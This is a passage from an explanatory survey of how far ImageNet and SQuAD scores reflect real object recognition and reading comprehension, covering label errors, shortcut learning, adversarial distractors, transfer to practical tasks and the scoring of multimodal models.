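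ImageNet's top-5 metric saturated first. Meta Pseudo Labels has a top-5 error of 1.2%, or about 600 images. On 4,150 images, the original label names something absent although another class is present, so the system's five guesses included the wrong label on at least 3,550 of them. Top-1 accuracy on the original labels can still rise, because a system can learn more of the labellers' habits, but a further gain is weak evidence of better recognition. The photographs are still useful for comparing systems. On the 28,685 with one class and a correct original label, EVA-02 makes about 890 errors, and its lead of 0.9 points over Noisy Student is too large to be due to chance.

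SQuAD 2.0's ceiling is harder to estimate. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable validation questions and found that 7% had an answer. If the same is true of the test set, a flawless system would lose about 3.4 points on those questions alone. Because the sample is small, the real loss could be from 1.4 to 6.8 points, which puts the ceiling between about 93 and 99. The leading F1 of 93.2 may already have reached it. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) found that SQuAD 2.0's format still separated strong systems from weak ones, but that other datasets were better at telling the strongest apart.

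## Whether high scores show object recognition and reading comprehension

In 2017, two Stanford researchers added an irrelevant sentence to SQuAD paragraphs, and the average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36. A year later, a group in Tübingen found that networks trained on ImageNet tended to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Systems can evidently answer correctly on either benchmark by using shortcuts, which are cues that lead to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. But some of these failures became rarer as training sets grew, and people rely on some of the same cues.

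### Matching words and answer types

One SQuAD question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building work on palaces and churches, then lists examples with dates, ending with St. Kazimierz Church and the years 1688–1692. A program can find the answer by picking the date nearest the church's name, without connecting the examples to the earlier sentence about building work as a reader can.

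Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, turned this trick into a rule. The program should choose a phrase of the type the question calls for, with as many of the question's words nearby as possible. They then built a system that could do little else. It gave every phrase of up to ten words the score

score = type match + context match

Type match measures how well a candidate answer suits the question's opening words, such as "when" or "what year". Context match depends on how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the candidate. The system had an F1 of 56.2 on the validation questions, five points above Stanford's baseline and about 20 below the best systems of the time.

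The three researchers' second system, FastQA, closed most of that gap with a slightly more complex design. It reads the passage in order with a recurrent network, which carries information from word to word. A plain version scored 58.2. Marking each passage word that also occurs in the question raised the score to 71.8. On the hidden test set, the finished FastQA had an F1 of 77.1 in December 2016, when the best single system from another team had 77.9. Adding an attention layer of the kind most teams were using raised FastQA's F1 to 78.9. Much of that year's inventive work therefore added a point or two beyond good word matching.

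Weissenborn and colleagues examined individual answers from FastQA and found that 44 of 50 correct ones fitted the rule of choosing a phrase of the right type near the question's words, and that 35 of 55 mistakes came from following it. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA chose Tibetan Buddhism instead of Taoism. The mistakes are better evidence that FastQA relied on the rule, because a careful reader's answers would mostly fit it too. Correct answers are nearly always of the right type and usually appear near the question's words.

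A cruder shortcut would be to ignore either the question or the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this with QANet, then at the top of the SQuAD ranking. They trained one version on passages paired with random questions, and another on questions paired with random words that included the possible answers. QANet's F1 was 79.1 with intact data, 14.8 with only the passage, and 4.0, about the same as guessing, with only the question.

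Other reading tests were much easier to answer from only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of program-generated puzzles, a system got more than half the answers right from the passage alone. On some fill-in-the-blank questions from children's books, a system did better without the passage than with it. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". Their result is consistent with the finding on word matching, because matching words also requires both the question and the passage.

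### Adding a distracting sentence

If systems mostly match words, a sentence with the right words and the wrong meaning should fool them. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes a program that produces such sentences. One SQuAD paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF, one of the early attention systems, correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

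The program replaces names and numbers in the question with similar ones, and some other words with their opposites. It then generates a fake answer of the right type and uses about 50 grammar rules to combine the two into a statement. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then correct the grammar and remove any sentence that answers the original question.

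Jia and Liang ran two tests with these sentences. In the milder test, they added one approved sentence chosen at random. In the harsher test, they tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The table gives F1 on 1,000 validation questions for some of the sixteen systems and for people. The human answers are the majority choice of three crowd workers.

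| | Original paragraph | One random sentence added | Most damaging sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's baseline | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Average of all 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

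The well-known fall from 75 to 36 comes from the harsher test, which exaggerates the problem a little because it counts the worst of several attempts. This lowers people's scores too, since they also make occasional mistakes. With a single randomly chosen sentence, the systems lost 29 points on average and people lost three. In the harsher test, the four systems studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 97% of their mistakes, compared with 27% of people's new mistakes.

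From Stanford's baseline to ReasoNet, F1 rose by 31 points on the original paragraphs and by 19 points with a random sentence added, so nearly two thirds of the gain remained. The ranking changed more than it did on newly collected questions, with one ensemble dropping from second place to tenth.

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined why some distractors work and others fail. It used 100 of the altered paragraphs to measure how much each word of the question influenced a later system's answer. A distractor could succeed when the added sentence changed a meaningful word that had almost no influence on the answer. For example, a system that ignores "Super" has little reason to prefer the Super Bowl to the Champ Bowl.

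Training BiDAF on altered paragraphs raised its F1 in the harsher test from 35 to 70. But when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the retrained system scored only 39. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake names. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposed inserting the distractors at random positions during training, so that a model could not learn to identify them by position.

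### How SQuAD 2.0 answered the criticism

Rajpurkar and colleagues cited both lines of criticism when they introduced SQuAD 2.0, in which about half the test questions have no answer. The unanswerable questions are about things in the paragraph, which also contains a plausible but wrong phrase of the right type, so neither part of the word-matching rule can identify them as unanswerable.

The crowd workers wrote unanswerable questions in many ways. In a sample of 100 questions, 21 changed a name, number or date, 20 used an opposite, and 9 added or removed a negation. Another 24 asked about something the paragraph did not state, such as who discovered the plague bacterium when the text says only that it caused the Black Death.

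The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were much harder for systems than ones generated by Jia and Liang's rules, and one strong architecture's F1 fell from 86 on SQuAD 1.1 to 66 on SQuAD 2.0. Even so, the best systems passed the human score within ten months. Matching words and answer types cannot explain scores this high, because the paragraphs for unanswerable questions also contain a phrase that looks like an answer. A system with an F1 above 90 must usually be able to tell whether the paragraph supports an answer, which is a good part of what people mean by reading comprehension.

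A system that scores well on SQuAD 2.0 may have been helped by the habits of the workers who wrote the questions. One unanswerable question is "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" If workers often made questions unanswerable by inserting "never", a system could learn to abstain when it sees the word. Repeating Kaushik and Lipton's question-only experiment on SQuAD 2.0 would be a simple way to measure how much such clues raise scores.

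### Which objects systems recognised on ImageNet

An ImageNet score is an average over 1,000 classes, and accuracy varies widely between them. The ImageNet organisers took, for each class, the best accuracy that any entry had achieved in the contests from 2012 to 2014. With five guesses per image, these results averaged 94.6%. The best 121 classes had perfect scores, while the worst was at 59%. With 100 test images per class, chance can change a class's score by about ten points, so most of the 41-point spread is real. The hardest classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

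The organisers also compared accuracy on groups of classes, matched for how much of the picture the object fills. Accuracy was 97.0% on natural objects and 92.8% on man-made ones. It was 90.5% on objects without surface texture, such as punching bags, and 94.6% on objects with a little texture, such as horses. The difference between these two texture groups remained when the organisers looked at natural and man-made objects separately.

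Systems easily classified very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, with 96.4% accuracy. But when they also had to mark where the object was, they succeeded on only 73.4% of these classes' images, compared with 82.4% for merely large things such as lions and killer whales. The organisers explained that very large objects tend to appear in distinctive surroundings, so a system can classify a bridge correctly without being able to locate its edges. These comparisons only hint at how the systems worked, since plain objects may be harder to recognise anyway. Experiments that alter the pictures give more direct evidence.

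### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture belong to different things. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

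When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. The figure was 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. AlexNet was the oldest and least accurate of the four networks, so later gains in accuracy did not bring the networks closer to the human preference for shape.

A system can get a large part of its ImageNet score from small details such as fur, feathers or the weave of a basket, without recognising shapes. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, networks that process an image only in small patches and cannot use how distant patches are arranged. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its error of 13.6% is lower than the 16.4% with which AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With patches nine pixels wide, accuracy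 was still 70%.

The preference for texture comes more from the training images than from the network's design. The Tübingen group replaced the textures in ImageNet's training images with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised top-1 accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. The same design could therefore learn shapes with little change in its ImageNet score, so the score gives very little indication of whether a network relies on shape or texture.

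### Backgrounds and unusual views

To measure how much networks depend on what surrounds an object, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and calculated

background gap = accuracy with a background from the same group − accuracy with a background from a random group

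A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with the object pasted onto a background from the same group, and 76.3% of those with it pasted onto a random background. The background gap is the difference between the last two figures, or 6.0 points. It compares only pasted images because cutting and pasting itself makes an image harder to classify. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks in the comparison, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points.

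Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, put 40% to 50% of images in the right group, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network assign the image to the background's group instead of the object's. They tried many backgrounds on each object, so this is a worst case, and the background gap is a better guide to ordinary use.

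Rising ImageNet scores came partly from better use of backgrounds. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds without any object. But accuracy rose faster on pictures with misleading backgrounds, and the background gap tended to shrink, from 13.6 points for the least accurate of the five networks to 7.8 for the most accurate.

Photographs on the web also tend to show things from a standard angle. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, networks from AlexNet to the leading ones of 2018 scored 40–45% lower than on ImageNet, a much larger drop than on the photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure.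 Later networks still did better than earlier ones, so the ranking of the systems again changed less than their scores.

Part of the loss in accuracy is due to how Barbu and colleagues ran the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that they gave whole, cluttered scenes to systems built to name a single object. A network that names the bed in a picture of a chair on a bed may still have recognised the chair. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), recommends accepting a label for any object in the picture, much as later graders of ImageNet did. It still describes ObjectNet as a valuable test because the objects vary in so many ways.

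*Objaverse* (2022) avoided clutter by rendering 3D models of objects on a plain background, each from 12 random angles. It tested versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. These versions recognised far more objects from at least one of the 12 angles than from a single random angle. The difference overstates the effect of viewpoint, because 12 attempts give more chances to be right than one. Even so, the models' accuracy clearly depended on viewpoint after training on captioned web images.

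### Accuracy and the visual cortex

Networks trained to recognise objects can predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that is important for object recognition. At first, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted this activity better, which suggested that progress on the benchmark was also progress towards human-like vision.

The trend later reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with recordings of neurons in two monkeys. For each network, they fitted a linear formula to predict the neurons' activity from that of the network's units, then tested it on an image left out of the fitting. Networks had become progressively worse at predicting the neurons' responses as their ImageNet accuracy rose. One network with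 a top-1 accuracy of 84.9% predicted them no better than another with 74.3%.

The recordings also showed that the neurons responded mostly to the parts of a picture containing faces, other objects, and things that usually appear near faces, while the best-matching units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with the added goal of relying on the parts of an image that people had marked as informative. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the standard ones, which suggests that the mismatch comes more from how developers train networks than from their design.

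Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the electrodes were in areas chosen for their response to faces, but the same reversal appeared in three other sets of recordings. The more important limitation is that a machine can recognise objects without working like a brain. The finding is therefore a reason not to treat ImageNet accuracy as a measure of human-like vision, but it is much weaker evidence against treating it as a measure of recognition.

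### When a shortcut is a reasonable cue

People also use context to identify objects, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The ImageNet organisers attributed one of their trained annotator's advantages over GoogLeNet to it. For example, a person can infer that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill. Xiao and colleagues trained a network to rely less on backgrounds by randomly swapping them in its training pictures. Its accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds rose by 17 points, but it did worse on ordinary photographs.

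Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where someone will use the system. Suppose a network lets the background decide on a share r of all pictures. If the background points to the right class on a share c₁ of those pictures in the test and c₂ in actual use, the network loses

r × (c₁ − c₂)

of its accuracy when it leaves the test. With r = 10%, c₁ = 90% and c₂ = 40%, that is five points. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, c₂ may be almost as high as c₁, since most of the fish in people's pictures are in water. For a camera above a conveyor belt in a fish market, the background is no help at all. An ImageNet score cannot reveal r, which is why the experiments with altered pictures are worth having even if nobody will ever photograph a cat with elephant skin.

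This defence works less well for the SQuAD distractors. The added sentence is about another player in another game, and a reader who takes the answer from it has misread it. Sentences made to mislead are rare in real documents, so an F1 of 36 doesn't estimate how well those systems would have done in practice. But similar names and dates often appear close together, for instance in a company report that gives the same measure for several years, and a system that mainly matches words would be unreliable there.

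### What changed with more training data

Geirhos, the texture study's first author, reported with Narayanappa and colleagues in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that much of the gap had closed. They tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, repainted pictures and photographs with noise or blur. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Larger training sets made the biggest difference. Models of standard design did far better when trained on 14 million to 940 million images than on ImageNet's 1.28 million. A Vision Transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average over all 17 sets.

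The people in this comparison saw each image for only 0.2 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that cut short any further processing. The researchers reasonably wanted to compare networks with the brain's first rapid pass through an image, but people would have done better with more time. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced a newer set of distorted images for models trained on web-scale data, gave its 19 participants 2.5 seconds per image.

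Equal accuracy can also hide different mistakes. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree in being right or wrong on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two observers who are each right 95% of the time, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. If their mistakes never overlap, observed agreement is 0.90 and error consistency is about −0.05. If they make exactly the same mistakes, error consistency is 1. By this measure, most models made much the same mistakes as each other, but different mistakes from people. More training data brought models closer to people on many, but not all, of the image sets.

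Several approaches had also strengthened the preference for shape, though no model had quite reached the human level. Shape mattered less for robustness than the 2018 results had suggested. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it, made networks rely much more on shape, but it also made them more vulnerable to random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by half.

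Of these failures, sensitivity to surroundings has the most recent evidence. *How Far Is Too Far?* (November 2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with "semantic distance". Its controls place cut-out objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds to test recognition without a scene that could help or mislead. For reading, the distractor results all come from systems that predate BERT, so they are not evidence about the language models of 2025 and 2026. Those models are trained on far more text and do not depend on SQuAD's training questions, so finding out whether distractors mislead them requires new experiments. The same caution applies to the exact percentages for texture and backgrounds, most of which describe networks trained only on ImageNet.

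## Whether gains carry over to other tasks and to practical use

Networks that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on other collections of web photographs, but later ImageNet gains came with almost no improvement on several tasks in medicine and farming. General ability also no longer reliably predicts a high ImageNet score. In 2026 GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5% on ImageNet, slightly below VGG-19, a network design from 2014.

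### Naming an object and locating it

The ImageNet competition included a transfer test of its own. From 2011, teams could also compete at locating objects in the same photographs. A system still made five guesses, but it had to draw a box with each one. A guess counted only if the label was right and the box had an overlap of more than 0.5 with a true one, where

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

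A box of exactly the right size placed a third of its width too far left has an overlap of 0.5, so it narrowly fails.

Between the first contest of each kind and 2014, the winning classification error fell by a factor of 4.2, but the winning localisation error fell by a factor of only 1.7. Anyone who judged progress in locating objects by the classification error would have greatly overestimated it. This pattern changed after 2014. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the winning errors up to the last contest, shown here in percent.

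| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 26 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Localisation | 43 | 34 | 30 | 25 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 |

Progress in classifying ImageNet objects carried over to locating them, but a few years late. After 2014, classification error fell threefold and localisation error fourfold, with most of the drop in localisation error coming in 2015, the year of ResNet. The Oxford team that won the 2014 localisation contest labelled the object correctly but failed to draw an accurate enough box around it in about 18% of images. For the 2017 winner, that share was about 3.5%.

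A third contest asked systems to find every instance of 200 kinds of object. Systems were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The best score rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.73 in 2017. In 2014 a team from Amsterdam scored 0.32 with the contest's own training data and 0.35 after adding the classification photographs, so the classification data directly improved the score, but only slightly.

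### Other collections of web photographs

Researchers commonly adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new task. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether a network with higher ImageNet accuracy is a better starting point. They tried 16 networks, with top-1 accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including ones of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes.

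They compared accuracies on a scale of log odds:

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, going from 50% to 67% counts about as much as going from 98% to 99%, because both double the odds of a right answer. They then averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets and correlated the average with its ImageNet accuracy.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 when the network was left unchanged and only a simple classifier was trained on the output of its last internal layer. It was 0.96 when the whole network was fine-tuned, but only 0.55 when each design was trained from scratch on the new data. With training from scratch, the correlation was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, which could be chance, and 0.86 on the larger ones.

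Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 only when they retrained every network with the same settings. With the versions that developers had published, the correlation for networks used without fine-tuning was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training settings, including dropout. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but changed accuracy on the new datasets by as much as the difference between the best and worst networks. A laboratory that adopted one of them for a small gain on ImageNet could therefore make its network a much worse starting point for other work. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, though fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the loss in accuracy.

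On two of the datasets, network designs that scored higher on ImageNet also did better, but pretraining on ImageNet added little. The best network recognised car models with 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when pretrained on ImageNet. For aircraft, its accuracy was 88.8% and 89.0%.

### Datasets collected for a practical purpose

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, mostly through keyword searches, much like ImageNet's photographs. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) therefore chose six datasets that specialists had collected for practical tasks. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, and tuned the training settings separately for each. For networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the table shows how much the score on each task, out of 100, rose with every ten extra points of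 ImageNet accuracy.

| Task | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images of human cells | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, improvements in network design after about 2014 made almost no difference. The largest gain came on microscope images and one of the smallest on ordinary photographs of leaves, so similarity to ImageNet does not explain the pattern. The range of networks does not explain it either, because the weakest network in the earlier study also scored above 70%.

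A task might show no gain because the networks have already reached its ceiling. That is probably true of the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored at least 98.5%. The eye disease task, from a public Kaggle contest, still had room for improvement, but a better ImageNet network did not raise the score. Fang and colleagues submitted a ResNet-50 and the much deeper ResNet-152, which scored 0.896 and 0.890 on the contest's measure of agreement with doctors. The winning team scored 0.936 by combining several networks, and a single older design from that combination reached 0.927. The winners had used extra training images, more varied distortions of those images and other changes specific to the task.

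The study has two weaknesses. Its eye-disease test had only 732 images, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points at 85% accuracy, too large to detect a small real gain. On melanoma, the networks' ranking followed ImageNet more closely when the researchers measured accuracy instead of the contest's metric. But they also repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, one of the web datasets, and found the strong correlation again, so their training method did not cause the difference. ImageNet scores probably predict performance well on other web photographs but poorly on specialised images, at least among networks that are already fairly good.

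Changing the pretraining data helped more than changing the design. A large version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images, beat all the ImageNet networks on four of the six tasks, and a version that took larger images did even better.

### Household objects around the world

Even for everyday objects, accuracy depends on where the picture was taken. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested five commercial services, from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and a ResNet with 78.8% ImageNet accuracy. They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that also records each household's income. They removed abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes. People judged whether any of a system's five best guesses matched the label, so a guess did not need the label's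 exact wording.

DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems mistook a piece of soap in a Nepalese home for food. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap partly to ImageNet and similar collections, which were gathered using English search terms and contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Labels also account for some of the gap, because Dollar Street names some objects by their use. For example, "refrigerators" in a poor household may be pots for keeping food cool.

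Higher ImageNet scores did not close the accuracy gap between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models. For each extra point on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.18 points on ImageNetV2 and by an average of 1.44 across ObjectNet and two datasets of drawings and other artistic renditions, but by only 0.53 on Dollar Street, which has photos from homes around the world. The gap between European and African homes more than tripled from the weakest model to the best, because accuracy in Europe improved almost twice as fast.

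The tripling overstates the problem, partly because a weak model gets few pictures right anywhere, so its gap between regions has to be small. Region and income are also hard to separate in Dollar Street, where 55% of the African pictures but none of the European ones come from low-income homes, according to the image counts in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023). On GeoDE, a second set of household photographs, Richards and colleagues found that accuracy improved at similar rates in all regions. The best CLIP model had a gap of 6.5 points on GeoDE, compared with an average of 5 for ResNets, and 17 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 14.5.

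People in poorer countries did benefit from the progress on ImageNet, but their disadvantage persisted. In early experiments, retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures cut that gap by more than two thirds on both datasets. The models had apparently already learned most of the visual features they needed, but training on ImageNet's photographs had done little to make them use those features.

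### From benchmark methods to products

Both benchmarks influenced products mainly through the methods that scored best on them. Networks designed for ImageNet became components of systems that detect objects and trace their outlines, and by 2019 object recognition was part of photo albums, image search and aids for blind people. The best-documented example for reading is Google's and Microsoft's use of BERT in their search engines. SQuAD was a reasonable guide for that choice because it ranked methods in much the same order as a dataset of real search questions did.

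SQuAD is less closely connected to today's assistants. Like BERT, they are pretrained on ordinary text, but they are not fine-tuned on SQuAD's questions as BERT was. SQuAD helped show that pretraining worked, but it doesn't measure how much pretraining contributed to writing, conversation or programming, because it tests none of them.

### General-purpose models on ImageNet

The leading models of 2026 do not score near the top on ImageNet, which suggests that its scores do not measure general visual ability. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set and tested three multimodal models alongside older kinds of system. SigLIP 2 was trained to match pictures with captions, and EVA-02 is a specialised ImageNet classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent and excludes photographs with no valid class.

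| | Original labels | Corrected labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 69.5 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

(The last two columns use the corrected labels.)

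Correcting the labels narrows the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 from 19 points to 14. It does not narrow it further because GPT-5.4 also gets 19% wrong on photographs with a single class and a correct original label, compared with 3% for EVA-02 (third column). A lack of training on ImageNet's labels does not fully explain this difference, since SigLIP 2 was not trained on them and comes within three points of EVA-02. But SigLIP 2 chooses from the 1,000 class names, while GPT-5.4 was not given the list.

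A model that answers in words needs some procedure to turn its answer into one of the 1,000 classes. For the scores in the table, the researchers showed the model a photograph, asked what it was, and gave a few sample answers to indicate how specific to be. A second program, a text encoder, then turned the reply and all 1,000 class names into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The class name closest to the reply became the model's answer. One model replied "camera lens" to a photograph labelled "lens cap". This was a sensible description of part of the picture, but it was counted as an error because "camera lens" is not a class.

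### How far the procedure moves the score

The same group had already compared several procedures in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), using 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and leaving out most wild animals. In one version, the model could answer freely, as above. In another, the prompt listed all 1,000 class names, and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. A third version also used the list but matched answers outside it to the closest name. The table gives accuracy on the original labels, in percent.

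| | Free answer | List of names | List, with stray answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

No single procedure is best for all models. The list raised GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by nearly 19, because LLaVA-OneVision did not keep to the list on 27% of the images. Two laboratories using different reasonable procedures could therefore disagree about which of two models recognizes images better.

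Many tests of multimodal models use multiple choice, which is far easier than choosing from the full list of labels. On 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the recorded label and three random ones. It scored 90.7% when the three alternatives were labels that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% with the full list. A single model's score can vary by almost 29 points across procedures, about as much as the record ImageNet score rose between 2012 and 2023.

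Scores also depend on details that few papers would mention. To save money, Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images at a time. When all ten came from the same class, its accuracy was 86.0% instead of 75.8%, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. Asking Qwen3-VL for a class number instead of a name lowered its accuracy by 16 points.

GPT-5.4 has a published score only for free answers. If the list helped it as much as it helped GPT-4o, its score would rise from 72.5% to about 78%, still well behind EVA-02. The specialised classifier does seem better at sorting photographs into these 1,000 classes. Nobody seems to have published ImageNet scores for the flagship models released later in 2026.

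EVA-02's lead over Gemma 4 is much less secure when the test changes. Volkov and colleagues cropped tightly around every labelled object, producing 96,051 small pictures. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0% and Gemma 4's from 75.4% to 59.7%, putting Gemma 4 slightly ahead. When they widened the crops as far as they could without including another labelled object, EVA-02 led again, by 78% to 66%. Both models face a handicap in the tight-crop test, because EVA-02 learned from whole photographs and Gemma 4 has to choose from a list that includes 120 dog breeds.

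Label quality can also change which model scores higher. An expert relabelled 159 photographs from four classes in the weasel family, where the original labels are especially bad (nearly all the "black-footed ferrets" are pets of another species). EVA-02 beat GPT-4o by 74% to 64% on the original labels, but GPT-4o won by 84% to 81% on the expert's. That six-picture lead could be luck, but EVA-02's ten-point lead clearly came from the original labels.

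### Language models on SQuAD

Stanford's SQuAD ranking has no entries from current language models. One reason is probably the rules, which would require a company that only sells online access to its model to hand the model over. Anyone can test a model on the public validation questions instead, but these have been online with their answers for years, so training data taken from the web may well include them.

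When a language model scores below the specialised systems, as an early ChatGPT did on SQuAD 2.0, the reason may be how it phrases its answers and not how well it reads. SQuAD's scoring program expects a phrase copied from the paragraph, and an assistant normally replies in sentences. If a reply has n words and includes all m words of the reference answer, its precision is m/n and its recall is 1, so

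F1 = 2m / (m + n)

The longer the reply, the lower the score, however correct it is. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the reference answer "gravity", the scores are:

| Answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "gravity" | 1 | 1 |
| "It falls because of gravity." | 0 | 0.33 |
| "According to the paragraph, precipitation falls under gravity." | 0 | 0.25 |

The second answer is right and scores 0.33. The answer that got Nikola Tesla's residence permit backwards scored 0.86.

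Full-sentence replies are penalised even more on unanswerable questions. The scoring program counts only an empty answer as abstaining, so "The paragraph does not name the treaty" scores 0 on both EM and F1. A model that understood every question in SQuAD 2.0 perfectly but always replied in full sentences would have an EM of 0, while a program that always abstains scores 48.9. If the model's correct replies averaged an F1 of 0.33 on the answerable questions, its F1 over the whole test would be about 17 out of 100.

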